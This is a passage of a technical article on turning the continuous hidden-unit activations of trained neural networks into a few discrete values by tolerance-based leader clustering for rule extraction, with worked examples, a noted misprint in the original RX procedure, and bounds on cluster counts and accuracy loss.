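# Discretising the hidden-unit activations of a trained neural network by clustering with a tolerance

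## What hidden activations are and why one would make them discrete

The hidden units of a neural network compute intermediate numbers, called activations, which can fall anywhere in a continuous range. Discretising the activations means replacing the many values a unit takes on data with a few representative ones, so that a person can list the network's internal states and write down which output follows from each. One simple way is to cluster the values with a tolerance. Each activation joins the nearest existing cluster if its distance from that cluster is within the tolerance, and otherwise starts a new one. The method dates from the mid-1990s, when data mining researchers wanted to turn trained networks into readable rules.

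### A three-layer classifier

The usual setting is a network that sorts examples into classes. Lu, Setiono and Liu (2017), in *NeuroRule*, a paper first published in 1995, use a typical one. Its input layer holds the attributes of one example, such as a person's age and salary, coded as numbers. Each hidden unit multiplies every input $x_\ell$ by a weight $w_{\ell m}$, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold $\tau_m$ and passes the result through the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from -1 to 1:

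$$\alpha_m = \tanh\Big(\sum_\ell x_\ell w_{\ell m} - \tau_m\Big), \qquad \tanh(z) = \frac{e^z - e^{-z}}{e^z + e^{-z}}$$

The result $\alpha_m$ is the activation of hidden unit $m$. The output layer has one unit per class. It weights the activations in the same way and applies the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

$$S_p = \sigma\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m v_{mp}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

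The predicted class is the one with the largest output.

A made-up network has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B, and receives the inputs 0.5 and 1.0. The first hidden unit has weights 2 and -1 and threshold 0.3, so its weighted sum is 1.0 - 1.0 - 0.3 = -0.3 and its activation is tanh(-0.3) = -0.291. The second has weights 1 and 1 and threshold 0.5, so its activation is tanh(1.0) = 0.762. The weights from the hidden units to output A are -2 and 3, and those to output B are 2 and -3. Output A has a weighted sum of about 2.87 and a value of 0.946, and output B has a value of 0.054, so the network predicts A.

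If the second input is lowered from 1.0 to 0.9, the activations become -0.197 and 0.716, and output A drops to 0.927. Both activations have changed, but the prediction is the same.

### Why the states defy listing

Tanh is strictly increasing, so different weighted sums produce different activations. In the small network above, a thousand examples with real-valued inputs will usually produce a thousand different pairs of activations. Lu and colleagues call the values "virtually continuous" when the data set is large. A table with one row for each pair would be as long as the data set, and it would almost never contain a row that matched a new example.

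A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so a layer of hidden units already has a finite number of possible states. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has about 2.1 billion numbers between -1 and 1, which gives a layer of three hidden units roughly $10^{28}$ states. That is far too many for a readable table, which should have perhaps a few dozen rows.

In the small network, we can replace the first hidden unit's two activations, -0.291 and -0.197, with their average, -0.244, and the second unit's activations with 0.739. Both inputs then share the same internal state, output A is 0.937 for both, and the prediction is still A.

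*Extraction of Symbolic Rules from Artificial Neural Networks* (Kamruzzaman and Islam, 2010) describes a network trained to tell benign from malignant breast tumours and pruned to a single hidden unit. On the 350 training examples, clustering reduced the unit's activations to three values: 0.987 for 238 examples, -0.986 for 106 and 0.004 for the remaining 6. The weights from the unit to the two outputs were 3.0354 and -3.0354. Ignoring any threshold at the outputs, an activation of 0.987 puts the first output at about 0.95 and -0.986 puts it at about 0.05, so both give a clear decision. An activation of 0.004 gives outputs of 0.503 and 0.497, so those six examples sit almost exactly on the boundary between the classes. This would be hard to spot in a list of 350 raw activations.

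### Pruning

A freshly trained network with hundreds of connections does not yield a table that short, so pruning comes first. Pruning removes connections and units while keeping the network's accuracy above a set level.

The pruning method of Lu and colleagues relies on a bound on how much deleting a weight can change the network's outputs. If inputs lie between 0 and 1, deleting a weight $w$ between an input and a hidden unit changes the unit's weighted sum by at most $|w|$. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the unit's activation also changes by at most $|w|$, and the weighted sum at an output changes by at most $|vw|$, where $v$ is the weight from the hidden unit to that output. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so the output changes by at most $|vw|/4$. Suppose every output for some example lies within $\eta_1$ of its target, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.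 The example then keeps its class if $|vw| \le 4\eta_2$ for every output and $\eta_1 + \eta_2 < 0.5$.

The guarantee covers one deletion at a time, but many small changes can add up, so the algorithm retrains the network after each round of deletions and stops when accuracy falls too low. If no weight satisfies the condition, it deletes the one with the smallest product anyway.

The paper's main example is an artificial task that assigns people to one of two groups by age and salary. The network began with 87 inputs, four hidden units and, by the paper's count, 386 connections (layers of that size would have 356). With the accuracy floor at 90%, pruning left 17 connections and three hidden units, and the network still classified 96.3% of its 1,000 training examples correctly. Pruning also limits how many different activations a hidden unit can take, before any clustering starts. The inputs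 in this task were all 0 or 1, so a hidden unit with $n$ inputs can take at most $2^n$ different activations, and one left with two inputs can take at most four.

### Rule extraction, accuracy and fidelity

Researchers made hidden activations discrete for rule extraction, which means deriving a symbolic description, such as a set of if-then rules, from a trained network. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) call a language symbolic if both people and computers can interpret it. Their paper, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, reviews 132 extraction methods.

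The result is judged by its accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of examples that the network, or the description, classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share of examples on which the description agrees with the original network, whether the network is right or wrong. Both measures also apply to a network with discretised activations. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that "fidelity" in the literature often means agreement with the training data instead of the network.

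A description of a network can be accurate but agree less well with the network itself. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* approximated networks by decision trees, which classify an example by a series of tests on its inputs. On a heart-disease data set, the network had an accuracy of 84.5% and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of the test examples. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the network reached 90.6% and the tree 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7%, so the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. Because the task has only two classes, exactly one of the two was right whenever they disagreed. The figures therefore imply that the tree correctly classified about 60% of the examples that the network got wrong.

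Extracted rules that don't reproduce the network's mistakes are welcome to a biologist who wants to find promoters, but much less useful to anyone who wants to know why the network makes those mistakes. Towell and Shavlik (1993) found this pattern in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. Their rules agreed with the networks on 93% and 99% of the training examples in two DNA tasks, but on only 31% and 10% of the examples the networks got wrong. The networks got few training examples wrong, so the last two percentages are imprecise, but high overall fidelity is clearly little evidence that the rules reproduce a network's errors.

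### Looking inside or asking from outside

Researchers commonly divide extraction methods into two families. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit a description to its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods use the network's weights, structure or activations. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) records that by 1995 there were enough techniques for a taxonomy. The division is still in use. *Bern2Edge* (2026) classes TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree-building algorithm, as pedagogical and DeepRED, which describes a deep network layer by layer, as decompositional.

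Querying is the more general approach, since TREPAN needs no particular architecture or training method and can query the network on invented examples where training data are sparse. But it does not describe the network's internal states. Clustering hidden activations is a decompositional method, because it requires access to every hidden unit, and it shares the main weakness of such methods, which is poor scaling. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) observes that recent decompositional methods typically scale only to very small networks, since the search space grows exponentially with the number of input attributes.

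### Before 1995

The earliest extraction methods, from the late 1980s, avoided the problem of continuous activations by assuming that each unit was either on or off. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives an example that shows why this was convenient. A unit has five on/off inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and -4, and it turns on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the sum is at least 10 whatever the other two inputs are. "If 1 and 2 and not 5, then on" is therefore a valid rule, and one can read it off the weights. But if inputs 1 and 2 are 0.8 instead of 1, the sum can be as low as 8, which is below the threshold, so the rule no longer holds.

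Towell and Shavlik stated the assumption that units are close to 0 or 1, and thought it mild because a steeper sigmoid pushes them towards those values. They were concerned about the size of the search, since the number of possible sets of incoming connections doubles with each connection. They report that Saito and Nakano, who in 1988 limited rules to four conditions, still obtained more than 400 rules for one output unit out of 23. To reduce the search, Towell and Shavlik clustered weights rather than activations, grouping connections of similar weight and giving each the group's average. In their worked example, a unit has four connections with weights near 1.1 and three with weights near 6.1. The four weak connections can never change the outcome, so the unit is on when at least two of the three strong inputs are on.

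The breast-cancer unit behaves like a switch for 344 of its 350 examples, but not all hidden units do. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes a network that Bochereau and Bourgine trained to make the opening call in bridge. They distinguished "hard" hidden units, which they could treat as having two values, from "soft" ones with graded outputs. The input to one soft unit varied linearly with the number of points in the hand, which bridge players also count, so forcing the unit to be on or off would lose most of that information. Craven argues more generally that hidden units in trained networks often use graded activations, and that methods that assume otherwise describe them badly.

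One alternative to discretising activations is to leave them continuous and reason about ranges. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun assigned each unit an interval in which its activation must lie. To test a rule of the form "if the inputs lie within these bounds, the class is C", he assumed that the class is not C, then narrowed the intervals forwards and backwards through the layers. If the constraints contradict each other, the rule is proved, because no input within the bounds can break it.

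The method produced long sets of rules. Thrun applied it to a network that modelled a robot arm, to separate safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Ten rules covered 30.2% of the possible positions, and ten thousand covered 84.4%. He doubted that compact rules exist for every network, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) holds that extracting rules after training introduces an "irreducible fidelity gap". Each of Thrun's rules is exact wherever it applies, so the gap in his case consists of inputs that no rule covers. Some finite set of rules exactly describes any network with discrete inputs and classes, as Craven notes, but the set may be too long for anyone to want to read.

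The other solution was to keep a table of states but allow each unit more than two values. Parts of this idea predate 1995. Giles and colleagues, working on networks that read strings of symbols, had divided each hidden unit's range into equal parts. Others, including Hanson and Burr, had clustered the activations of a whole hidden layer to see which examples the network treated alike. Lu and colleagues clustered each unit's activations separately, so that the data determined the discrete values, and checked that the network still classified accurately with them. This became the first step of their rule-extraction algorithm, RX. A companion paper, *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (Setiono and Liu, 1995), reported rules comparable with those of decision trees in accuracy, number and length. Craven granted that the rules were concise for networks with few hidden units, but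 thought the approach lacked generality because it depended on so many assumptions about the network and its training.

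## The clustering procedure, step by step

RX clusters the activations of one hidden unit at a time. It reads them in the order of the training examples and does not use the examples' classes. The only setting is the tolerance ε, a number between 0 and 1.

For each cluster $j$, the algorithm stores a position $H(j)$, the number of activations in the cluster, $count(j)$, and their total, $sum(j)$. Step 1 of RX, as Lu and colleagues define it, runs as follows:

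1. The first activation starts the first cluster, and its value becomes $H(1)$.
2. For each later activation δ, find the cluster whose position is nearest. If $|\delta - H(j)| \le \varepsilon$, δ joins that cluster, so $count(j)$ rises by 1 and $sum(j)$ by δ. Otherwise δ starts a new cluster with its own value as the position.
3. After the last activation, replace each $H(j)$ with the average $sum(j)/count(j)$. The averages are the unit's discrete values.
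4. Once every hidden unit has its discrete values, put them in place of the activations and measure the network's accuracy again.
5. If the accuracy is below the required level, lower ε and start again.

Each cluster's position stays at its founding value, the value that started the cluster, while the algorithm reads activations. The algorithm then replaces the positions with the averages.

### Eight activations

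Suppose a hidden unit produces the activations -0.95, 0.10, 0.90, -0.40, 0.45, 1.00, -0.90 and 0.05, in that order, and the tolerance is 0.6. (The 1.00 is rounded, since tanh never quite reaches 1.)

| Activation | Nearest founding value | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.95 | none yet | – | starts cluster 1 |
| 0.10 | -0.95 | 1.05 | starts cluster 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | starts cluster 3 |
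| -0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | joins cluster 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | joins cluster 2 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | joins cluster 3 |
| -0.90 | -0.95 | 0.05 | joins cluster 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | joins cluster 2 |

Cluster 1 holds -0.95 and -0.90, with an average of -0.925. Cluster 2 holds 0.10, -0.40, 0.45 and 0.05, with an average of 0.05. Cluster 3 holds 0.90 and 1.00, with an average of 0.95. The procedure has reduced eight activations to three discrete values. The assignment with the smallest margin was that of -0.40, which was within the tolerance of both -0.95 and 0.10 but was 0.05 closer to 0.10.

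The original paper contains a misprint, so anyone who programs the algorithm from it will get different numbers. When an activation joins cluster $j$, the printed version increases $count(j)$ but adds the activation to $sum(D)$, where $D$ is the number of clusters so far, so every joining value goes into the newest cluster's total. In the example, this gives "averages" of -0.475, 0.025 and 0.55, the first of which is far from the two activations it should represent. With more data, the results can even fall outside the range from -1 to 1. The misprint already appears in the 1995 proceedings paper by Lu and colleagues. Kamruzzaman and Islam (2010), in *An Algorithm to Extract Rules from Artificial Neural Networks for Medical Diagnosis*, restate the procedure with the chosen cluster's sum, which must be the intended version.

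Lu and colleagues also used a tolerance of 0.6 for their network that sorts people by age and salary. After pruning, its three hidden units had four, two and five binary inputs, and so at most 16, 4 and 32 different activations. Clustering the activations of the 1,000 training examples preserved the network's accuracy and left the discrete values -1, 0 and 1 for the first unit, 0 and 1 for the second, and -1, 0.24 and 1 for the third.

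### Putting the discrete values into the network

Lu and colleagues replace each activation with the average of the cluster it joined, whereas Kamruzzaman and Islam replace it with the nearest cluster average, even if that average belongs to a different cluster. The two rules agree in the eight-value example, but they can differ because the algorithm never reassigns an activation after placing it.

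The activations 0, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.55 from the earlier example form two clusters when the tolerance is 0.6. The first 0.55 joins the cluster at 0, the only one so far. Then 0.70 is too far from 0 and starts a second cluster, which the second 0.55 joins because it is nearer. The cluster averages are 0.275 and 0.625. Under the original rule, the first 0.55 becomes 0.275 and the second becomes 0.625, although the two activations are identical. Under the nearest-average rule, both become 0.625. The nearest-average rule also works for new examples, which have not joined any cluster, so it is the better choice for using the discretised network or describing it by rules.

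Kamruzzaman and Islam make one other change. They do not cluster a hidden unit whose output stays almost constant.

The loop of lowering ε and rechecking accuracy always ends if ε keeps shrinking towards zero and the required accuracy is no higher than the original network's. Once ε is smaller than the smallest gap between two different activations, every cluster contains copies of a single value, and the discretised network gives the same outputs as the original on the training examples. But clustering this fine doesn't reduce the number of distinct activation values, so the loop needs to stop much earlier to be useful.

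### The leader algorithm

The procedure is a form of the leader algorithm, which Hartigan recommends in his 1975 textbook *Clustering Algorithms* for a quick initial sorting of a very large number of objects. The user supplies a distance measure and a threshold. The first object becomes the leader of a cluster. Each later object joins a cluster if it is within the threshold of that cluster's leader, and otherwise becomes the leader of a new cluster. RX applies this to single numbers, with the founding values as leaders and the tolerance as the threshold.

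Hartigan's version keeps the leader as the cluster's representative, whereas RX switches to the average at the end. Hartigan's version also assigns each object to the first leader within the threshold, in order of creation, even if a later leader is closer, whereas RX chooses the closest cluster. The first-leader rule saves time but causes mistakes. Hartigan used the algorithm to match 20 pieces of a child's jigsaw puzzle by the shapes of their edges. With a threshold of 4 hundredths of an inch, it made seven correct matches and five false ones, and Hartigan blamed most of the false ones on the first-leader rule. With a threshold of 2 hundredths, it made ten correct matches and two false ones.

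For the eight activations, the first-leader rule would put -0.40 into the cluster of -0.95, and the averages would be -0.75, 0.20 and 0.95. There would still be three clusters, because an activation starts a new cluster when no founding value is within the tolerance, regardless of which clusters the other activations joined.

### Why order matters

The result changes if the same eight activations arrive in the order -0.40, 0.45, -0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 1.00, -0.90, 0.05. The first value, -0.40, starts a cluster, and 0.45 starts another because it is 0.85 away. Each of the six remaining values is within 0.6 of one of these two. The values -0.95 and -0.90 join -0.40, for an average of -0.75. The values 0.10, 0.90, 1.00 and 0.05 join 0.45, for an average of 0.50.

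The two discrete values now fit worse than the earlier three. Replacing an activation with its discrete value moves it by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.13 in the first order. Both 0.05 and 1.00 become 0.50, so if the network's output depends on the difference between them, the discretised network can no longer distinguish the examples that produced them.

The number of clusters depends on the order of the activations because each cluster covers everything within ε of its founding value, on both sides. If the founding value is -0.95, almost half of that range lies below -1, where the unit cannot produce values, and 0.05 and 0.10 are left for another cluster. If the founding value is -0.40, the range runs from -1 to 0.2 and includes them both. Of the 40,320 possible orders of the eight activations, 65% lead to three clusters and 35% to two.

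The clusters depend on the order of the training examples, which is usually arbitrary, so two people with the same network, data and tolerance can get different discrete values and, later, different rules. The accuracy check is only a partial safeguard. A bad set of clusters fails the check if it changes enough predictions, but RX then lowers the tolerance, even though another order might have given acceptable accuracy at the original tolerance.

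For a single hidden unit, changing the order of the activations can at most double the number of clusters. Suppose one order gives $K$ clusters. Every activation then lies within ε of one of $K$ founding values, and so in one of $K$ intervals of width 2ε. In any other order the founding values are also more than ε apart, so each interval contains at most two of them and there are at most $2K$ clusters. The number does double with a tolerance of 0.6 and activations of -0.5, 0 and 0.5, which form one cluster if 0 comes first and two if it comes last.

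A related result, which Hartigan sets as an exercise, holds for objects of any kind as long as the distance obeys the triangle inequality. If some order gives $K$ clusters at threshold $T$, then every order gives at most $K$ clusters at threshold $2T$. Two objects in the same cluster at threshold $T$ are each within $T$ of their leader, so they are within $2T$ of each other and cannot both be leaders at threshold $2T$. Each of the $K$ original clusters therefore contains at most one of the new leaders.

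### Removing the dependence on order

The simplest remedy is to sort the activations before clustering them. Sorting the eight values in ascending order gives averages of -0.75, 0.20 and 0.95, whatever order they originally came in. But the choice of ascending order is arbitrary, and descending order gives -0.925, -0.083 and 0.783 instead. Sorting also produces the largest number of clusters that any order can, because each founding value is as close to the previous founding value as the tolerance allows.

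Hartigan's sorting algorithm uses no leaders. It divides each value by the threshold and groups the values whose results have the same whole-number part. For a single hidden unit, this cuts the range into cells of width ε. With cell boundaries at multiples of 0.6, the eight activations fall into four groups, with averages of -0.925, -0.40, 0.20 and 0.95. The order of the values doesn't affect the grouping, and values in the same group always lie within ε of each other, but the boundaries are fixed regardless of where the data has natural gaps.

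Hartigan also describes a method that passes through the data many times. It starts with a central point, such as the mean, as the first leader, and the object farthest from it becomes the second. On each further pass, every object goes to its closest leader, and the object farthest from its leader becomes the next leader. Hartigan's version needs no threshold, but with a tolerance the method can stop when every value is within ε of its leader. The mean of the eight activations is 0.03, the next leaders are -0.95 and 1.00, and every value is then within 0.6 of a leader. The clusters are the same three as in the first order, with averages of -0.925, 0.05 and 0.95.

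Another option is to repeat the pass, starting each time from the averages of the previous one. Arnold reports in *Package {leaderCluster}*, the manual for an R implementation, that the leader algorithm typically settles after a few cycles and usually ends with fewer clusters than after a single pass. But repeating the pass does not remove the dependence on order. In the example, the two-cluster and three-cluster results are both unchanged when a second pass starts from their averages.

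Hruschka and Ebecken (1998), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks in Data Mining Applications*, changed the procedure more thoroughly. Their Modified RX takes the mean of all the activations as the leader and a multiple of their standard deviation as the tolerance. It groups every activation within that distance of the mean, removes the group, and repeats on the rest. The clusters do not depend on the order of the activations because the mean and standard deviation are the same in any order.

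But the mean of the leftover activations can lie in an empty region between two groups. With a multiple of 1, the first cluster of the eight activations contains -0.40, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45. The remaining four are -0.95, -0.90, 0.90 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The next cluster therefore groups -0.90 with 0.90, which are nearly opposite states for a tanh unit. Hruschka and Ebecken derive the rules for each class from its own activations, which makes such a mixture less likely but does not prevent it.

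The rules correctly classified 97.3% of the examples in a data set of iris flowers, compared with the network's 98%, but only 41% in a data set on diabetes, where answering "not diabetes" every time would give 65%. Hruschka and Ebecken attribute the failure to distributed representation, meaning that the network spread what it had learned over several hidden units, so no single unit's activations separated the classes.

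A single pass takes little time, so one can also keep the original procedure, run it on several random orderings of the examples and choose the result with the fewest clusters that passes the accuracy check. With ten random orderings of the eight activations, the probability of at least one two-cluster result is about 99%.

### How many clusters a unit can have

An activation starts a cluster only if it is more than ε from every existing founding value. As founding values do not move during the pass, all of them end up more than ε apart. If there are $D$ of them, the distance from the lowest to the highest is more than $(D-1)\varepsilon$. A tanh unit's activations lie between -1 and 1, so this distance is also at most 2. Hence

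$$(D-1)\,\varepsilon < 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D < \frac{2}{\varepsilon} + 1, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad D \le \left\lceil \frac{2}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With a tolerance of 0.6, a unit can have at most four clusters, however many examples there are. The limit is 20 for a tolerance of 0.1 and 200 for a tolerance of 0.01. For a hidden unit with a sigmoid, whose activations span a range of 1, it is $\lceil 1/\varepsilon \rceil$.

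A unit can reach the limit of four clusters at a tolerance of 0.6. For example, the activations -0.95, -0.30, 0.35 and 0.99 are all more than 0.6 apart, so each starts its own cluster. Most units have fewer clusters, like those of Lu and colleagues, which have three, two and three. The limit applies to each unit separately, so a whole layer can have many more joint states.

The proof depends on keeping each cluster's founding value fixed. If the procedure instead updated a cluster's average each time an activation joined, clusters could drift towards the ends of the range and leave space in the middle for new ones, and the limit on the number of clusters would no longer hold.

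Kamruzzaman and Islam describe the algorithm as placing candidates for discrete values at least ε apart. The values that start the clusters are that far apart, but the averages that replace them may be closer. Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.6, and 0 and 0.70 have started two clusters. If ten activations of 0.30 and ten of 0.40 follow, the 0.30s join the lower cluster and the 0.40s the upper one. The averages are then 0.27 and 0.43, which differ by much less than the tolerance. When two discrete values are this close, it is worth checking whether the network keeps its accuracy with the clusters merged.

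### How far an activation can move

Discretisation can change an activation by up to almost 2ε. An activation joins a cluster if it is within ε of the founding value, but discretisation replaces it with the cluster's average. That average is also within ε of the founding value, because every member of the cluster is, and it may lie on the opposite side of the founding value from the activation.

The extreme case is a cluster with a founding value $f$, one activation at $f - \varepsilon$ and $n$ activations at $f + \varepsilon$. The average and its distance from the lone activation are

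$$f + \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{2n+1}{n+2}.$$

The distance is ε for $n = 1$, 1.75ε for $n = 10$ and 1.97ε for $n = 100$. It never reaches 2ε, because the founding value is also a member of the cluster and pulls the average towards itself. With $f = 0$, $n = 10$ and a tolerance of 0.6, the procedure replaces an activation of -0.6 with 0.45, which reverses its sign.

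In the eight-value example, no activation moves by more than 0.5 in either order, so the tolerance of 0.6 happens to hold as a limit. In general, RX can move an activation by up to twice the tolerance, so setting the tolerance to $d/2$ guarantees that no activation moves by more than $d$. The R-universe documentation for Arnold's *leaderCluster* package mentions a similar effect, in which cluster centres move as the algorithm runs, so a cluster's final radius can be slightly larger than the one the user chose.

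### Running time

A pass compares each of $n$ activations with at most $D$ founding values, so it takes at most $nD$ comparisons, or $n\lceil 2/\varepsilon \rceil$ for a tanh unit. Lu and colleagues had 1,000 examples and three hidden units with eight clusters in total, which requires at most 8,000 comparisons. Hartigan estimated that finding the closest leader instead of the first acceptable one might take four or five times as many distance calculations, or more, but with so few clusters the extra computation hardly matters.

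The procedure also needs little memory. The pass itself stores three numbers per cluster, and as Hartigan notes, a computer can read the data once from disk without holding them all in memory.

The time grows as the tolerance shrinks, because there are more clusters to compare. Arnold also warns that very small radii slow the procedure, though the R package handles hundreds of columns and hundreds of thousands of rows in under a minute on a modest machine. For a single hidden unit, the founding values are points on a line, so a program can avoid the slowdown by keeping them sorted and finding the nearest by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about eight comparisons for 200 clusters.

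## How the tolerance affects accuracy

The accuracy lost at a given tolerance depends on how far clustering moves the activations and how close each example lies to the boundary between two classes.

### From the hidden layer to the outputs

As the sigmoid is increasing, the predicted class is the one with the largest weighted sum, $z_p = \sum_m \alpha_m v_{mp}$. The choice between classes $p$ and $q$ therefore depends on the sign of the gap

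$$g = z_p - z_q = \sum_m \alpha_m\,(v_{mp} - v_{mq}).$$

Clustering with tolerance $\varepsilon_m$ moves the activation of unit $m$ by less than $2\varepsilon_m$. In the worst case every unit moves that far in the harmful direction, so the new gap $g'$ satisfies

$$|g' - g| < 2\sum_m \varepsilon_m\,|v_{mp} - v_{mq}|.$$

If the network predicts $p$ and the gap is at least as large as the right-hand side, $p$ stays ahead of $q$. With more than two classes, the prediction stays the same if this holds for every class $q$ other than $p$. Output thresholds do not affect the bound because they are the same before and after clustering.

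In the made-up network introduced at the start, the weight differences between outputs A and B are -4 and 6. The input that gave activations of -0.291 and 0.762 has a gap of 5.73 in favour of A. A tolerance of 0.1 for both units can change the gap by less than 2 × (0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 6) = 2, so the network still predicts A. The prediction stays the same for any tolerance up to 0.286.

An input with activations of 0.30 and 0.15 is much closer to the boundary. Its gap is -1.2 + 0.9 = -0.3, so the network predicts B. If the cluster averages are 0.25 and 0.20, the gap becomes -1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2 and the prediction switches to A, although each activation has moved by only 0.05.

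Hidden units whose output weights differ more need a finer tolerance. In a network that Kamruzzaman and Islam trained to diagnose diabetes, one hidden unit had output weights of -1.153 and 1.153, and the other had -32.078 and 32.084. Fixing the weaker unit's activation at 0 for every patient would shift the gap by at most 2.31. Changing the stronger unit's activation by 0.036 would shift the gap by that much.

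Training can also build in a margin. Lu and colleagues train until the outputs for correctly classified examples lie within $\eta_1$ of their targets. If $\eta_1$ is 0.1, the winning output is at least 0.9 and the other at most 0.1, so their weighted sums differ by at least 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.39. In the made-up network, a tolerance of 0.219 would then be safe for every correctly classified example whose outputs are within 0.1 of their targets.

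### Tolerances small enough to change nothing

If the tolerance is below the smallest distance between a unit's different activations, clustering leaves every activation unchanged and so preserves every prediction on the training examples. Kamruzzaman and Islam warn that the number of discrete values can then be impractically large.

The tolerance required can be tiny. If 1,000 activations are drawn uniformly at random between -1 and 1, the two closest are on average about two millionths apart. With a tolerance smaller than the smallest gap, the unit has 1,000 discrete values, and a table of the network's states has one row per training example. One could make the same kind of table for a network that had memorised random class labels, so perfect training accuracy at such a tolerance is not evidence that the network works in a simple way. The table explains no more than a list of the training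 examples and the network's predictions.

The margin argument often allows a larger tolerance. With two classes and the same tolerance for all units, this tolerance is found by dividing each example's gap by $2\sum_m |v_{mp} - v_{mq}|$ and taking the smallest result. But a single example near the boundary can make this tolerance tiny too.

Neither guarantee covers unseen inputs. A new activation goes to the nearest cluster average, which may be much farther away than 2ε. If the training activations of a unit all lie near -0.9 or 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.1, a new activation of 0.1 moves to about 0.9, a shift of about eight times the tolerance. The new example may also produce a combination of discrete values that no training example produced, so a table of observed states has no row for it.

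The remedy is to compare the original and discretised networks on examples not used in training or clustering. If the two agree on all of 300 such examples, one can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of similar inputs, because a true disagreement rate of 1% would produce 300 agreements in a row only about 5% of the time.

### Why the bound is pessimistic

A tanh unit's activation is always less than 1 in absolute value, so without output thresholds no gap can exceed $\sum_m |v_{mp} - v_{mq}|$. If every unit has a tolerance of 0.5, the bound equals this sum, so at 0.5 or above it cannot guarantee any prediction, however confident the network is. However, Lu and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.6, and their network kept its accuracy.

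They also printed the network's outputs for all 18 possible joint states, from which one can work out the weights. The weights from the three hidden units are about -4.0, -7.6 and -6.1 to the first output and the same with the opposite sign to the second, so the absolute differences between the two sets add up to about 35. In the two joint states closest to the boundary, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.82, which is a gap of 3.0 before the sigmoid. In the other 16, the winning output is at least 0.89. The bound guarantees the prediction for an example with a gap of 3.0 only if the tolerance is at most 0.043, but the tolerance that worked was 14 times as large.

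The bound is so cautious because it assumes that every activation moves by nearly 2ε and that every movement harms the same prediction. Both are unlikely. Moving that far requires a very lopsided cluster. And since a discrete value is the average of its cluster, the movements within a cluster add up to zero, so some reduce the gap and others increase it.

A probabilistic bound takes this cancelling into account. Sakr, Patil and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning*, studied a linear classifier with rounded inputs, which does the same arithmetic as a two-class output layer reading discretised activations. They treated each rounding error as random and uniform between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, where Δ is the rounding step. If the weights are exact, the probability that rounding changes a prediction is at most

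$$\frac{\Delta^2}{24}\,\sum_m (v_{mp} - v_{mq})^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{g^2}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over examples. The variance of one rounding error is $\Delta^2/12$, so the variance of the error in the gap is $\Delta^2/12$ times the sum of squared weight differences. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, says that the error exceeds $|g|$ with a probability of at most this variance divided by $g^2$. Half of such errors increase the gap and do no harm, which turns the 12 into 24.

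Suppose rounding moves each activation in the made-up network by up to 0.6. The gap of 5.73 could then change by as much as 6.0, so the worst-case argument doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same. The chance of a changed prediction is at most 9.5% by the probabilistic bound, and if the two errors are independent, the exact figure is 0.1%. Clustering errors may not be uniform or independent, so these numbers are only estimates for RX.

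Examples near the boundary contribute much more because of the factor $1/g^2$, so halving a gap quadruples its contribution. On a breast-cancer data set, Sakr and colleagues met their accuracy target with 5 bits per input, or 32 levels, and 6 bits per weight. In *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks*, Sakr, Kim and Shanbhag (2017) derived bounds for networks with many layers. These bounds can be computed with back-propagation, the standard procedure for finding how each weight affects the output error.

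### Where the activations lie

The same tolerance can affect accuracy much more for some units than for others, depending on how their activations are distributed. If all of a unit's activations lie within 0.05 of either -1 or 1, every tolerance from 0.05 up to 1 gives the same two clusters, and no activation changes by more than 0.05. If the activations are spread evenly over the range, the error grows with the tolerance. With a tolerance of ε, a cluster that covers its full width of 2ε changes its members by ε/2 on average, or 0.3 for a tolerance of 0.6.

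Tanh is nearly flat at its ends, so large weights push activations close to −1 or 1. For example, weighted sums of 2 and 4 give 0.964 and 0.999. Small weights leave a unit in the nearly linear middle of its range, and Alexander and Mozer warn that one can no longer treat it as a switch there. *Empirical Explorations in Training Networks with Discrete Activations* (Baluja, 2018) examined networks with four hidden layers of 50 units, trained to reproduce an image, and found that most activations lay at the extremes.

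Pruning can undo this. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, trained tanh networks with three hidden layers on 20 logical formulas until the networks classified every combination of inputs correctly. They then extracted rules from decision trees fitted between the layers. They either let the tree-fitting procedure set the cut points on each unit's range or allowed cuts only at zero, which leaves each unit two values.

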